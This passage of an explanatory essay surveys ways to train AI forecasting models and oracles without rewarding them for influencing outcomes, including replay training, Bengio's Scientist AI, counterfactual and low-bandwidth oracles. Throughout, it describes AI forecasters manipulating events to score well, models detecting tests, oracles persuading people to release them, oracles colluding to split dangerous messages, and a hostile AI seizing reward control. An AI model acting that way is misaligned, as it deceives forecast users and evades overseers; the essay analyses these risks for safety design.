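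In Hudson's toy environment, predictors trained with no safeguard became more accurate about the action the simulated user chose, but much less accurate across all eight possible actions. The user's results stopped improving early in training. Hudson's training method directly calculated how each forecast would change the user's choice, so a language model learning by trial and error would probably take longer to learn to influence that choice.

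Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to score some kinds of advice. If a funder asks an oracle which research project is most likely to succeed, the funder can pay for both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random from the same list, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. This keeps the oracle from getting credit for the effect of the money, but it could still get credit for the effect of its endorsement unless the researchers and judges don't know which project it chose.

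A person choosing between two jobs can't take both to provide the comparison. For personal decisions like this, a developer could avoid the problem during training by using choices that people made and judged before the oracle gave any advice.

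## Training only on outcomes fixed before the answer is given

A developer can apply the same idea to forecasts of every kind by asking only about events that have already happened. In replay training, the model sees the world as it stood on some past date and predicts what came next, while the trainers already know the result. One round goes like this:

1. The developer picks a past date, say 1 March 2026, and gathers only information published by then.
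2. The model reads it and answers a question about a later event, such as whether a central bank raised interest rates by 1 May.
3. The training program looks up the outcome and scores the answer.
4. The program makes high-scoring answers more likely, just as it would in live training.

The question covers two months, but the central bank made its decision long before the model answered, so the score arrives almost at once. The influence *b* from the worked example is exactly zero, so an honest forecast earns the best average reward. The influence is also zero for a question asked as of 2006 about 2016, although the longer nominal delay makes the question harder.

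The model might still be able to influence the grading. If a person or program reads the model's answer before deciding what happened, a persuasive answer could earn a better score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, prevent this by using a separate language model, the resolver, to decide from later news whether the event happened. The model in training, the predictor, has access only to text from before the cutoff date. The resolver has no access to the predictor's answers, and the researchers settled all the outcomes before training began. The resolver's mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the predictor can't cause those mistakes.

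### What replay training has achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events a few days to several weeks away. As in their 2025 work, they compared four answers to each question, but this time they used the log score as the reward. They limited every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible reward was about −6.9 instead of minus infinity.

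They then tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus. Training lowered its average Brier penalty from 0.247, barely better than answering 50% to every question, to 0.179. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model only lowered the penalty to 0.239, and a model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. Research agents collected background on each question beforehand. On a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Without the research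 and Mantic's forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points. Mantic rewarded the model with the Brier score because training was less stable with the log score.

A model that reasons badly will still often guess the right answer to a yes-or-no question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, therefore trained a model on questions such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Language models generated about 52,000 of these questions from 248,000 news articles. The trained model, OpenForecaster8B, gives an answer and the probability that it is right. Another language model judges whether the answer matches the true one, so the separation is less complete than in *Future-as-Label*. A forecaster might learn wording that gets wrong answers marked correct, but it still couldn't change who became prime minister.

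In 2026, one developer built a replay version of the internet for training forecasting models. The models could search old versions of Wikipedia and archived news, and any web page they opened was a saved copy from before the cutoff. One of these models entered live Metaculus contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars. This is modest evidence that skill learned on old questions carries over to open ones.

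Replay also works for forecasts that a model updates over time. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles, so a model can return to the same question on successive past dates. *AlphaBet* uses this approach for training and scores the forecast from each date against the final outcome. A model trained this way can practise updating its forecast without getting repeated chances to influence the outcome.

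### Information from after the cutoff

Replay only teaches forecasting if the model can't find out what happened. Chandak and colleagues avoid ordinary search engines, even ones that let users set a latest date, because publishers update old articles and later events affect how search engines rank results. They use fixed monthly snapshots of the news instead. They also give the model only articles published at least a month before the question resolves.

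A question can also reveal its answer, because a language model writes it from an article that reports the outcome. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions without removing these hints, it got worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for hints. Removing the hints fixed this, but the model still needed three times as much data and computing power to do as well as one trained on fully filtered questions.

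A rough calculation shows how much a false clue can lower a model's reward. Suppose that, because of leaks, a certain kind of article predicts the outcome correctly in 95% of training questions, so the model learns to forecast 95% when it sees one. On live questions, nothing can leak. If the same kind of article is uninformative there and the event has a 50% chance, the model's average Brier reward is −0.45, much worse than the −0.25 it would get by forecasting 50%.

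The model may also have learned the outcome before replay training began. Chandak and colleagues note that the makers of the Qwen3 models never published a knowledge cutoff. When asked for it, the models' most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. A developer who guesses a cutoff that is too early will reward the model for remembering some outcomes instead of forecasting them.

Leaks give the model no influence over old events, but they could help it tell replay from live use. A model that recognised old questions could behave well on them and differently on new ones. The developer of the replay internet saw no sign that the model had detected the replay. But Bengio and colleagues point to growing evidence that language models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

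### How far ahead replay can reach

If a model's knowledge ends at date *K* and today is date *N*, a replay question has to be asked after *K* and resolve before *N*. Its horizon can't be longer than

*N* − *K*

In December 2026, a model whose training text ends in January 2026 can be trained on questions that look at most eleven months ahead. Training on ten-year questions like the one about the debt would require a model whose training text ends by December 2016.

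A developer could train a new model using only text from before 2017, but this would be expensive and would mean giving up a decade of text. Every later stage of training would need the same care, because example answers written in 2026 could reveal events from 2017 onward.

There is also too little history to learn from. A developer could write 10,000 ten-year questions as of 2016, but the answers would all come from the same decade, with the same pandemic and the same wars. A model rewarded on those answers might learn to expect a pandemic every ten years. Including earlier decades would address this, but each one requires a model whose training data ends before that decade begins, and earlier cutoffs leave less digital text to train on.

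The alternative is to train on short-horizon questions and hope that the skill extends to long-horizon ones. Chandak and colleagues found that their training made a model's long-term predictions much more consistent with each other. Consistency tests check, for example, whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to one. A forecaster can pass these tests and still be wrong, so the result is only weak evidence of long-term accuracy.

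### When the model's answers start to matter

An honest model and a score-maximising one earn the same reward on old questions. The table compares three rules that give the same answers on these questions but different answers once people act on the forecasts. It uses the worked example, where the event has a 30% chance if nobody reads a forecast.

| What the model reports | Influence of 0.3: report, then chance of the event | Influence of 0.6: report, then chance of the event |
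|---|---|---|
| The chance if nobody read its answer | 30%, then 39% | 30%, then 48% |
| A forecast that is accurate once people react | 42.9%, then 42.9% | 75%, then 75% |
| The forecast with the highest expected score | 37.5%, then 41.3% | 100%, then 90% |

On an old question, all three rules give 30%, so testing the finished model on held-out old questions can't distinguish them. Such a test also can't distinguish a foresight policy from a hindsight one.

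Reporting the chance an event would have if nobody read the answer isn't manipulative, but it makes the forecast wrong by 18 points when the influence is 0.6. A developer who noticed such errors would want the model to account for its own effect, and might therefore train it on live outcomes.

The model could learn a lot about influencing events without ever being rewarded for doing so. News archives describe credit downgrades that raised a country's borrowing costs and polls that changed how people voted. The model has to account for such effects to forecast well, and it could apply what it learned to its own forecasts.

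How the model uses that understanding may depend on its earlier training. Most replay projects start with a language model that has learned to imitate people, and developers have often also rewarded it for pleasing users or completing tasks. If the model picked up a habit of steering people towards some result, replay would remove the habit only if the habit lowered its scores on old questions, so a habit that appears only when its forecasts could influence someone could survive.

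### Training on live outcomes afterwards

A company with a good replay-trained forecaster will probably want to keep improving it on the questions its customers ask. Turtel and colleagues write that feedback loops of this kind are "under active exploration", though they didn't test any. Once the company publishes the forecaster's answer and trains on the outcome, the incentivized episode again lasts until the question resolves.

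How much this rewards influence depends on the details of the training. Suppose there are many similar questions with an influence of 0.6, and the model publishes 100% on half of them and 30% on the other half. The events happen 90% of the time after a forecast of 100% and 48% of the time after a forecast of 30%, so the average Brier rewards are −0.10 and −0.28. If the company reinforces the published answers according to their scores, the model will move towards 100%.

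The company could instead wait for the questions to resolve and then train the model on them, hiding everything that appeared after the original date, including the published forecasts. As with the repeated fitting described earlier, the model would not be rewarded for influencing the outcomes, and its forecasts would approach the accurate 75% over several rounds.

Comparing several answers to the same question has a similar effect. Suppose the model gives *K* answers, and the company publishes one at random and scores all of them on the outcome. The event's uncertainty affects every answer's average score equally, so it cancels out when the training program subtracts the group's average. If the other answers are all accurate forecasts, an answer that differs from them by *d* scores worse than they do, on average, by

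*d*²(1 − 2*b*/*K*)

With four answers, distorting one lowers its relative score unless the influence is above 2, meaning that each extra percentage point in the forecast adds more than two points to the event's chance. A company doesn't get this protection if it publishes a single answer and compares its score with a typical score from other questions. Comparing scores also doesn't help to choose between several forecasts that would each come true.

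Choosing between models could bring the incentive back even if the company trained only on old questions. For example, it might release several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) for a month each and keep the one whose published forecasts scored best.

### A rule for the whole training process

Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, in which no part of the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its deployed answers. The rule covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint, and it applies to predicted effects as well as real ones.

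*The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can forecast the result accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then losing on purpose. A predictor trained only on outcomes fixed before it answers never gets a reward that depends on what its forecast caused, so training gives it no reason to make its forecasts come true.

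The proposed system, Scientist AI, learns from a fixed dataset that developers first label to separate facts from claims. A measured temperature counts as a fact, but if a newspaper states that the national debt will double, the dataset records only that the newspaper made the statement. The predictor must estimate how likely the claim is to be true, treating the claim as one possible explanation of why people said what they did.

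Its target is the probability that Bayes' rule gives each statement. If *P*₀ is a broad set of starting beliefs that favours simple explanations and *D* is the dataset, the target is

*P*₀(statement | *D*)

The training objective is zero only when the predictor matches this target on every question. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but training can penalise it only for forecasting those effects wrongly, not for which effects it causes.

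Most replay training nearly follows the rule. Turtel and colleagues used outcomes that were settled in advance and didn't select among checkpoints. The larger difference is that they began with an ordinary language model and used reinforcement learning, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from the beginning on labelled data, so that it doesn't pick up human goals by imitating human writing. Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the predictor would not be trained by reinforcement learning.

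Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Roughly, if two futures look equally likely given the past, training has to treat them symmetrically. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right each turn, and the chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the marker to position 5 without losing accuracy, by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

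Under the symmetry requirement, a predictor that gives the marker a 75% chance of moving right at position 3 must also give it a 75% chance of moving left at position −3. This rules out steering the marker towards 5, but not towards 0, which fits the pattern. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. A question about the national debt, for example, has no obvious symmetry of this kind.

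### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues plan to release the predictor's answers through a guardrail, which withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a set limit. A predictor would usually have to underestimate the harm many times in a coordinated way to raise them that far.

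Their main theorem says that the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

*C* × *R*

If all the predictors that random starting values could produce were sorted into groups with similar training scores, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

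The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes *C* exists, but nobody can calculate either number in practice. The argument that *R* is tiny relies on how many errors a harmful plan would need. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to make 10,000 wrong safety judgments, 100 for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

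A neural network's errors are often far from independent. One mistaken belief about what harms vulnerable people could cause the predictor to make all 10,000 errors, and the chance of making them all would then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but without independence there is much less reason to think *R* is so small.

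The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of related work by Bengio and collaborators, asks whether developers can enforce the condition behind a safety guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was meant to show. This is worth asking about *C* too, because the assumption that training doesn't much favour dangerous predictors is already a large part of the conclusion. Researchers could test the assumption by searching predictors with similar scores for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, although finding none wouldn't prove it.

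The bound also assumes that the guardrail works well when the predictor is honest, and that nobody chose the data or the starting beliefs to produce harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result doesn't cover honest one-off mistakes or deliberate misuse. A forecaster that shifted its debt forecasts by a few points to make the debt more predictable probably wouldn't count as dangerous.

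### Later outcomes in the next training run

The dataset is fixed only within one training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record the effects of a predictor's answers and include them in the data for a later run. Suppose a predictor publishes its 80% debt forecast in 2026, lenders react, and the debt passes the threshold by 2036. A new predictor trained in 2037 would learn from that outcome. Neither run breaks the rule, because the new predictor isn't rewarded for causing the outcome and the 2026 predictor is no longer in training.

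Over several runs, though, a growing share of the data would come from a world that earlier predictors had influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, note that a model's influence often shows up as a change in the data after developers start using the model. If the 2026 forecast caused the debt it predicted, the new predictor would be trained on a record in which the warning looked correct.

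Scientist AI would handle this better than a system that learns only from outcomes, because the dataset can record that someone published the 80% forecast. The next predictor could then attribute some of the rise in debt to the forecast. But the data wouldn't show what would have happened after a forecast of 20%, so the predictor would have to estimate that from other questions.

A bigger problem arises when people choose what to train next. If a company keeps a predictor's design because its published forecasts came true, it selects for whatever made them come true, including any influence the forecasts had on events. Bengio and colleagues say deployment outcomes shouldn't shape the selection of future predictors, but their bound covers only a single predictor. A company would find that rule hard to follow, since customers will want the forecaster with the best record. In Krueger and colleagues'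 experiments, selecting between learners brought out incentives that ordinary training had left hidden.

This selection would be slow with ten-year questions, because each generation of predictors could be scored only after a decade. With questions that resolve in a month, a company could run a dozen rounds in a year.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Bengio and colleagues address performative prediction by having the predictor estimate, for each forecast *q* the system might publish, how likely the event would be if it published *q*. Ordinary code outside the predictor, which they call the scaffold, then looks for a *q* that matches the predictor's estimate. In the worked example with an influence of 0.3, the scaffold would choose the accurate forecast of 42.9% instead of the best-scoring 37.5%.

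When several forecasts would come true, people decide in advance how the scaffold should choose among them. In the bank example, where 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate, the scaffold would publish 10% under a rule that favors less harm. The forecast still influences the outcome, but people can inspect the rule used to choose it. They may disagree about the rule, particularly for forecasts of the national debt, where a lender and a finance minister could want different forecasts to come true.

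Sometimes no forecast matches, as in the social distancing example. The scaffold would then publish the forecast with the smallest error, which might still be badly wrong. It could instead publish nothing, but even that may affect people, since depositors might take a missing bank forecast as bad news. Bengio and colleagues measure harm relative to staying silent and acknowledge that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

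The approach depends on the predictor knowing what each forecast would cause. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay about an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system can't learn causes just by observing, and needs to act or make assumptions about causes. A reply to the essay points out that some useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes usually come before their effects.

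The objection is weaker for topics such as medicine, where the dataset can include experiments already done. It is stronger for the effects of the predictor's own forecasts, because those forecasts don't exist until someone uses it. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Those results would show that forecasts can have effects, but probably not how lenders would react to a forecast about 2036.

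The essay also argues that agents that seek out information will do better science, so a lab building Scientist AI would always be behind its competitors. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and worry that it may arrive too late to matter.

### Using a predictor to choose actions

A predictor without goals can still help a user pursue theirs, if the user asks how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal and then takes the best one. In discussions of the earlier proposal, one critic gave the example of a model that only rates chess moves, which becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender replied that training is still more likely to create a dangerous agent when it rewards real-world outcomes, and that the risk is greater when those outcomes are further away.

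Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his group now wants to build agents this way on purpose. He worries that an agent searching for highly rated actions will find ones the predictor has wrongly judged safe. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each judgment is, so that the system can reject questions it might get wrong. The published bound doesn't cover such agents, and Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor itself on feedback from its actions would bring back the pressure they want to avoid.

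The same method works for forecasts. A finance ministry that wants lower debt could ask the predictor what would happen after each forecast the ministry might publish, and publish the one predicted to lead to the lowest debt. That forecast could be false even if all the predictor's answers were honest.

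## Hiding the answer until the question resolves, or restricting what it can say

Replay training can't reach 2036, because nobody knows yet how the debt question will turn out. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that learns from open questions but gains nothing by influencing them. They call it the counterfactual oracle, and it relies on a random draw that takes place after the oracle has answered:

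1. The oracle answers a question, for example by giving an 80% chance that the debt will exceed a year's national income.
2. Usually, the system then gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down. Only afterwards do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, the system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. After an erasure, an automated system waits until the question resolves, compares the hidden answer with the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

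The reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity it has to predict, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I*_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

Call the chance of an erasure ε. The oracle's average reward for answering *o* is then

ε × E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*)

where the second factor is its average score when an erasure, *E*, happens. An ordinary oracle can sometimes raise its score by using *o* to change *F*. After an erasure nobody has read *o*, so for every possible answer

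E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*)

The report can no longer affect the event, which is what proper scoring rules assume, so the oracle does best by answering

*o* = E(*F* | *E*)

This is the outcome the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer. The size of ε doesn't change the best answer, because it scales the reward for every answer equally. In the worked example, the best report is 30% at every level of influence, including 0.6, where the ordinary Brier reward is highest for a report of 100%. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing either, because people only see answers that have already earned zero.

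The oracle must not be able to influence the random draw that decides whether its answer is hidden or published. Under the Brier score, a hidden answer earns at most zero and a published one earns exactly zero, so an oracle that could affect the draw would have an incentive to get its answer published. Adding 1 to the score for hidden answers would reverse that incentive.

In training, a developer would do better to skip the update for published answers than to score them as zero. If 1% of answers are erased, scoring the rest as zero would mean that 99 of every 100 updates add only noise, because they don't depend on accuracy. Rubi and Johannes describe a version that updates the model only on erased cases.

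In an online discussion of the design, a reader asked whether the oracle might plan for the day when somebody reads its answer. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone does. The episode lasts until the outcome is known only if the answer is erased. For the debt question, the incentivized episode is therefore still ten years long when the answer is erased, but the answer can't influence anything during those years. When the answer isn't erased, it may have a great deal of influence, but none of that influence affects the reward.

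Hiding the answer stops only the answer itself from influencing events. A model with a hindsight policy could still use its other work to make a hidden forecast come true. Not telling the model which forecasts the system hides would reduce this incentive. If the system hid 1% of forecasts, the model's average stake in an 80% forecast would fall from 0.6 to 0.006.

### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to zero. If people do see it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes

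0.7 × (profit without a forecast) + 0.6 × (forecast)

A company that would have made a profit of 6 therefore makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The oracle was a small neural network that predicted a company's profit from its name. It learned only from cases in which its forecast was erased.

The AI's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden but not when they were published, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if no forecast were published. Even once it predicts those profits perfectly, every company's actual profit is 30% higher than the published forecast, which gives an average squared error of about 19 that more training can't reduce.

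To account for its own effect, a forecast would have to be 1.75 times the profit the company would make without one. For the company that would have made 6, that forecast is 10.5, and it would be accurate because publishing it would raise the profit to 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's forecast is less accurate but has much less effect on the company.

The network was far too simple to plan anything, so the experiment shows what the reward favours but not what training would select in a more capable model, which was Christiano's question.

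### Reading a forecast that assumes no readers

Heitzig objects that such forecasts are conditional on nobody reading them, so anyone who has read one knows that condition is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast describes a world where nobody read it instead of the actual one. In the worked example with an influence of 0.6, it is 18 points too low.

How much this matters depends on why people ask. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose readers take precautions, so that the influence is −0.2. They learn from a forecast of 30% how large the danger is if nobody reacts, and their reaction then cuts it to 24%. An investor, however, wants to know what the share price will be after everyone else has read the forecast too.

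Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead, chosen so that it stays correct however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, the range runs from the event's probability without a forecast to the fixed point people would reach by asking repeatedly. With an influence of 0.3, that is 30% to 42.9%. The oracle has nothing to choose because a rule set in advance determines both ends, but the reader gets a vaguer answer.

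### Why the draw comes after the answer

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues for training on a random sample of live cases. A model that developers train once and then release can fail because the world changes, or because it learned patterns that held only in its training data. Fresh cases help with both problems. Developers also choose the sample after the model answers, so a model that can't predict which cases they will choose can't behave well only on those. Replay training lacks this safeguard because a model might recognise old questions.

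The safeguard works on average, so it can miss rare failures. If one answer in a hundred were manipulative, and 10 of 1,000 answers were hidden while people read the other 990, the hidden sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing a manipulative answer.

### The price of a ten-year delay

Suppose people ask an oracle 1,000 ten-year questions a year, and each answer has a 1% chance of erasure. Each year's questions produce about ten scored answers, and the first scores arrive after a decade. By then, the system has to keep about 100 answers secret.

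When events have a 70% chance, ten scores are too few to reliably distinguish a forecaster who says 70% from one who always says 50%. The first forecaster does better by an average of 0.04, but the standard error of an average over ten such forecasts is about 0.06.

The table shows the effect of higher erasure rates. The target in its last column is 5,120 answers, the number of questions Turtel and colleagues used to train the model in *Future-as-Label*.

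| Erasure rate | Answers people can read each year | Answers hidden each year | Hidden answers after ten years | Years of asking to collect 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 10 | 100 | 512 |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 51 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 10 |

The last answers in each row then take another ten years to resolve. With one-month questions, 1% erasure would still produce only ten scored answers a year, but each score would arrive within a month, and the system would be hiding about one answer at a time.

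Some questions also require people to act without reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn to answer this only if people test the treatment after the answer is erased. For a ten-year question, they would have to commit to a ten-year trial without seeing the forecast.

Under erasure, hidden answers influence nobody, so developers can safely use the 2036 scores to train whichever model has replaced the 2026 one. The newer model could also answer the same questions by replay, and their outcomes would show what happens when no forecast is published.

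*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same proposal for medical risk scores. One such score estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If researchers later update the score using all patients, aspirin will have prevented some cases among the women rated as high-risk, so the new score will underestimate the danger. The remedy is to withhold the score from a random group of patients, treat them according to best practice without it, and fit the new score to that group alone.

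Patients whose scores are withheld miss the benefit of the score, but if this group is too small, everyone else gets a less accurate one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total harm from withheld and inaccurate scores grows no faster than *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*. At that rate, eight times as many patients means about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. They argue that withholding no scores can be less ethical, because the inaccuracy then affects the whole population.

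An oracle's developers have a harder job than the hospital. Pre-eclampsia appears within months, and one woman's score has little effect on another woman's pregnancy. An oracle's forecasts may take years to resolve, and many may be about the same thing, such as a country's national debt, so revealing one could affect the outcome that the others predict.

### Assuming an erasure that never happens

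Developers could avoid the wait by having the oracle simulate the erasure, as Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle does. It plans its answer using a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen, and then displays that answer in the real world. But its records contain no examples of people seeing a blank screen, so it has to predict their reaction without direct evidence. Real erasures would supply that evidence. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated system could also learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them just as little about the question at hand.

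*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar approach for Scientist AI, which would be asked questions that assume its output has no influence, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. But if that assumption contradicts all the training data, any probability may look valid. The paper therefore proposes adding a second copy of the system, which estimates whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm but doesn't change the prediction.

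These designs don't require a random draw or keeping answers secret for ten years, but nobody can check the answers against a world that never existed. Rubi and Johannes worry that training may therefore favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict over realistic ones.

### How hidden answers leak

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn developers not to ask a second oracle a question after the first oracle's answer has been erased. If the first oracle expects this, its best answer is E(*F* | *E*₁), the expected outcome when only its own answer is hidden. That outcome includes the effect of people reading the second answer. The user wanted E(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the expected outcome when people read neither.

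Rubi and Johannes think this rule would be hard to keep, because people want answers to all their questions and will ask again in different words. A finance ministry that asks about the debt every month for ten years asks 120 times. If each answer has a separate 1% chance of being hidden, there is a 70% chance that at least one will be. But the ministry would still read almost all the others, so the hidden answer would be scored against an outcome that the oracle's other debt forecasts could have influenced.

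Like the repeated fitting described earlier, training on such scores moves the forecasts towards a fixed point. Exaggerating still doesn't improve the oracle's score, because a hidden answer can't change the outcome, but the oracle could again settle on a forecast that causes a bank run.

A developer could make one draw for a whole topic instead of one for each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share an erasure, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. The finance ministry would then face a 1% chance of getting no debt forecasts at all for ten years. Someone would also have to decide which questions belong to the topic, because forecasts of growth and interest rates affect the debt too.

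Other companies' oracles cause the same problem. In Rubi and Johannes' semiconductor example, hiding one company's answer doesn't help if people can read the other's. If each company hides its answer in a separate 1% draw, both answers are hidden for only one question in 10,000 on average. A shared draw would solve this if rival companies could agree on one and it also covered every other forecaster influential enough to affect the outcome.

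An oracle could instead predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have good reason to build another one. Predicting a world with no oracles at all would prevent this, though Rubi and Johannes note that nobody knows how to train for it, and that such a world might differ too much from the real one to be useful. They suggest replacing the oracle in the imagined world with a simpler forecaster that gives a fixed set of probabilities. Developers might be able to do this in practice by publishing a simple model's forecast after each erasure and scoring the hidden answer on what follows. If the simple model forecast 30% in the worked example with an influence of 0.3, the oracle would learn to forecast 39%. Users would have less reason to ask elsewhere, because they would still receive a forecast.

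### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. It picks from a short list of answers that its owners have checked for safety. The most extreme version can only say yes or no, and neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the owners could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

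Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers restricts what it can argue for, but even a one-word answer can change the outcome. Suppose the oracle in the worked example may report only 0% or 100%. With an influence of 0.3, it scores better by reporting 0%, and the event keeps its 30% chance. With an influence of 0.6, it scores better by reporting 100%, which raises the event's chance to 90%. The design therefore suits questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer, or "top answer preserving" questions, where the best answer is the same whether or not people see it.

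The oracle must also receive its whole reward for one answer before it gives the next. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle names the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has |*L*| companies and the chosen one finishes in place *r*, the reward is

(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1)

First place earns 1 and last place earns 0. After a week, the owners give the reward and the episode ends.

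This rule exists because safe answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the owners trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each, at 5 bits per half. If neither half can be checked without the other, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second.

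With ten-year questions, that means one answer per decade. An owner who instead asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions in a year, without waiting for any to resolve, receives 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters.

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask either kind of oracle. Entrants had to choose the length of each episode and explain how to calculate the outcome. The oracle had to receive its reward by the end of the episode, so if the real outcome was still unknown, someone had to estimate it. In Armstrong's example, the oracle chooses which of a million AI safety projects to fund, and the funder compares its choice with a random one after a year. This keeps the episode to a year, but it rewards the oracle for choosing projects that look good by then, even if their real value takes ten years to appear.

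According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work. The winner, Wei Dai, proposed asking which posts on a research forum would be most popular in some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. Readers would get the research early, and if the answer was erased, the researchers would write it as usual. This gives people a reason to want long delays, because an oracle predicting ten years ahead could deliver ten years of research at once.

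### Messages relayed from the future

A contestant called cousin_it won $150 for finding a flaw that gets worse with long delays. Suppose a hostile AI will take control of the world in 2034. An oracle answering a ten-year question in 2026 has no information about whether an erasure will follow, so it has to give the same answer either way. If there is an erasure, the hostile AI can open the stored answer in 2034 and enter the highest possible reward. It might do this only for answers containing instructions that would help people build a similar AI sooner. The oracle then has an incentive to include those instructions, and if there is no erasure, people read them in 2026.

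Wei Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would gain nothing in its own world by giving this reward. It would have to care about what happens in the other case, where people read the message. The oracle doesn't need such an unusual motive, since it only has to predict who will control its reward. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists control of the reward by a hostile agent, possibly an unfriendly government, among the problems that erasure doesn't solve.

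Several oracles could relay a message over a longer period. Suppose the hostile AI arises in 2044, too late to reward an oracle that answers in 2026 about 2036. An oracle answering in 2035 about 2045 could still expect a reward from it, and might give an answer that leads people to build such an AI in 2035. That AI would exist before 2036, so it could reward the 2026 oracle for passing the message further back. Armstrong noted that the chain depends on a hostile AI arising eventually, so it can make one arrive earlier but can't create one. He later accepted that two oracles might create one to reward them both, if they could cooperate without communicating.

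All this is very speculative, and today's forecasting models are nowhere near making such plans. The simplest and most plausible part of the worry is that a hostile party is more likely to gain control of the scoring system within ten years than within a week.

One precaution is to use only short-range oracles whose forecast periods never overlap, but this would need worldwide agreement. In the contest discussion, cousin_it and another participant arrived at a less restrictive rule, under which everyone stops using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure. No later oracle can then pass a message back to the hidden answer, though a hostile AI that arises on its own during those *N* days still could. Customers could buy "erasure insurance" to cover the interruption.

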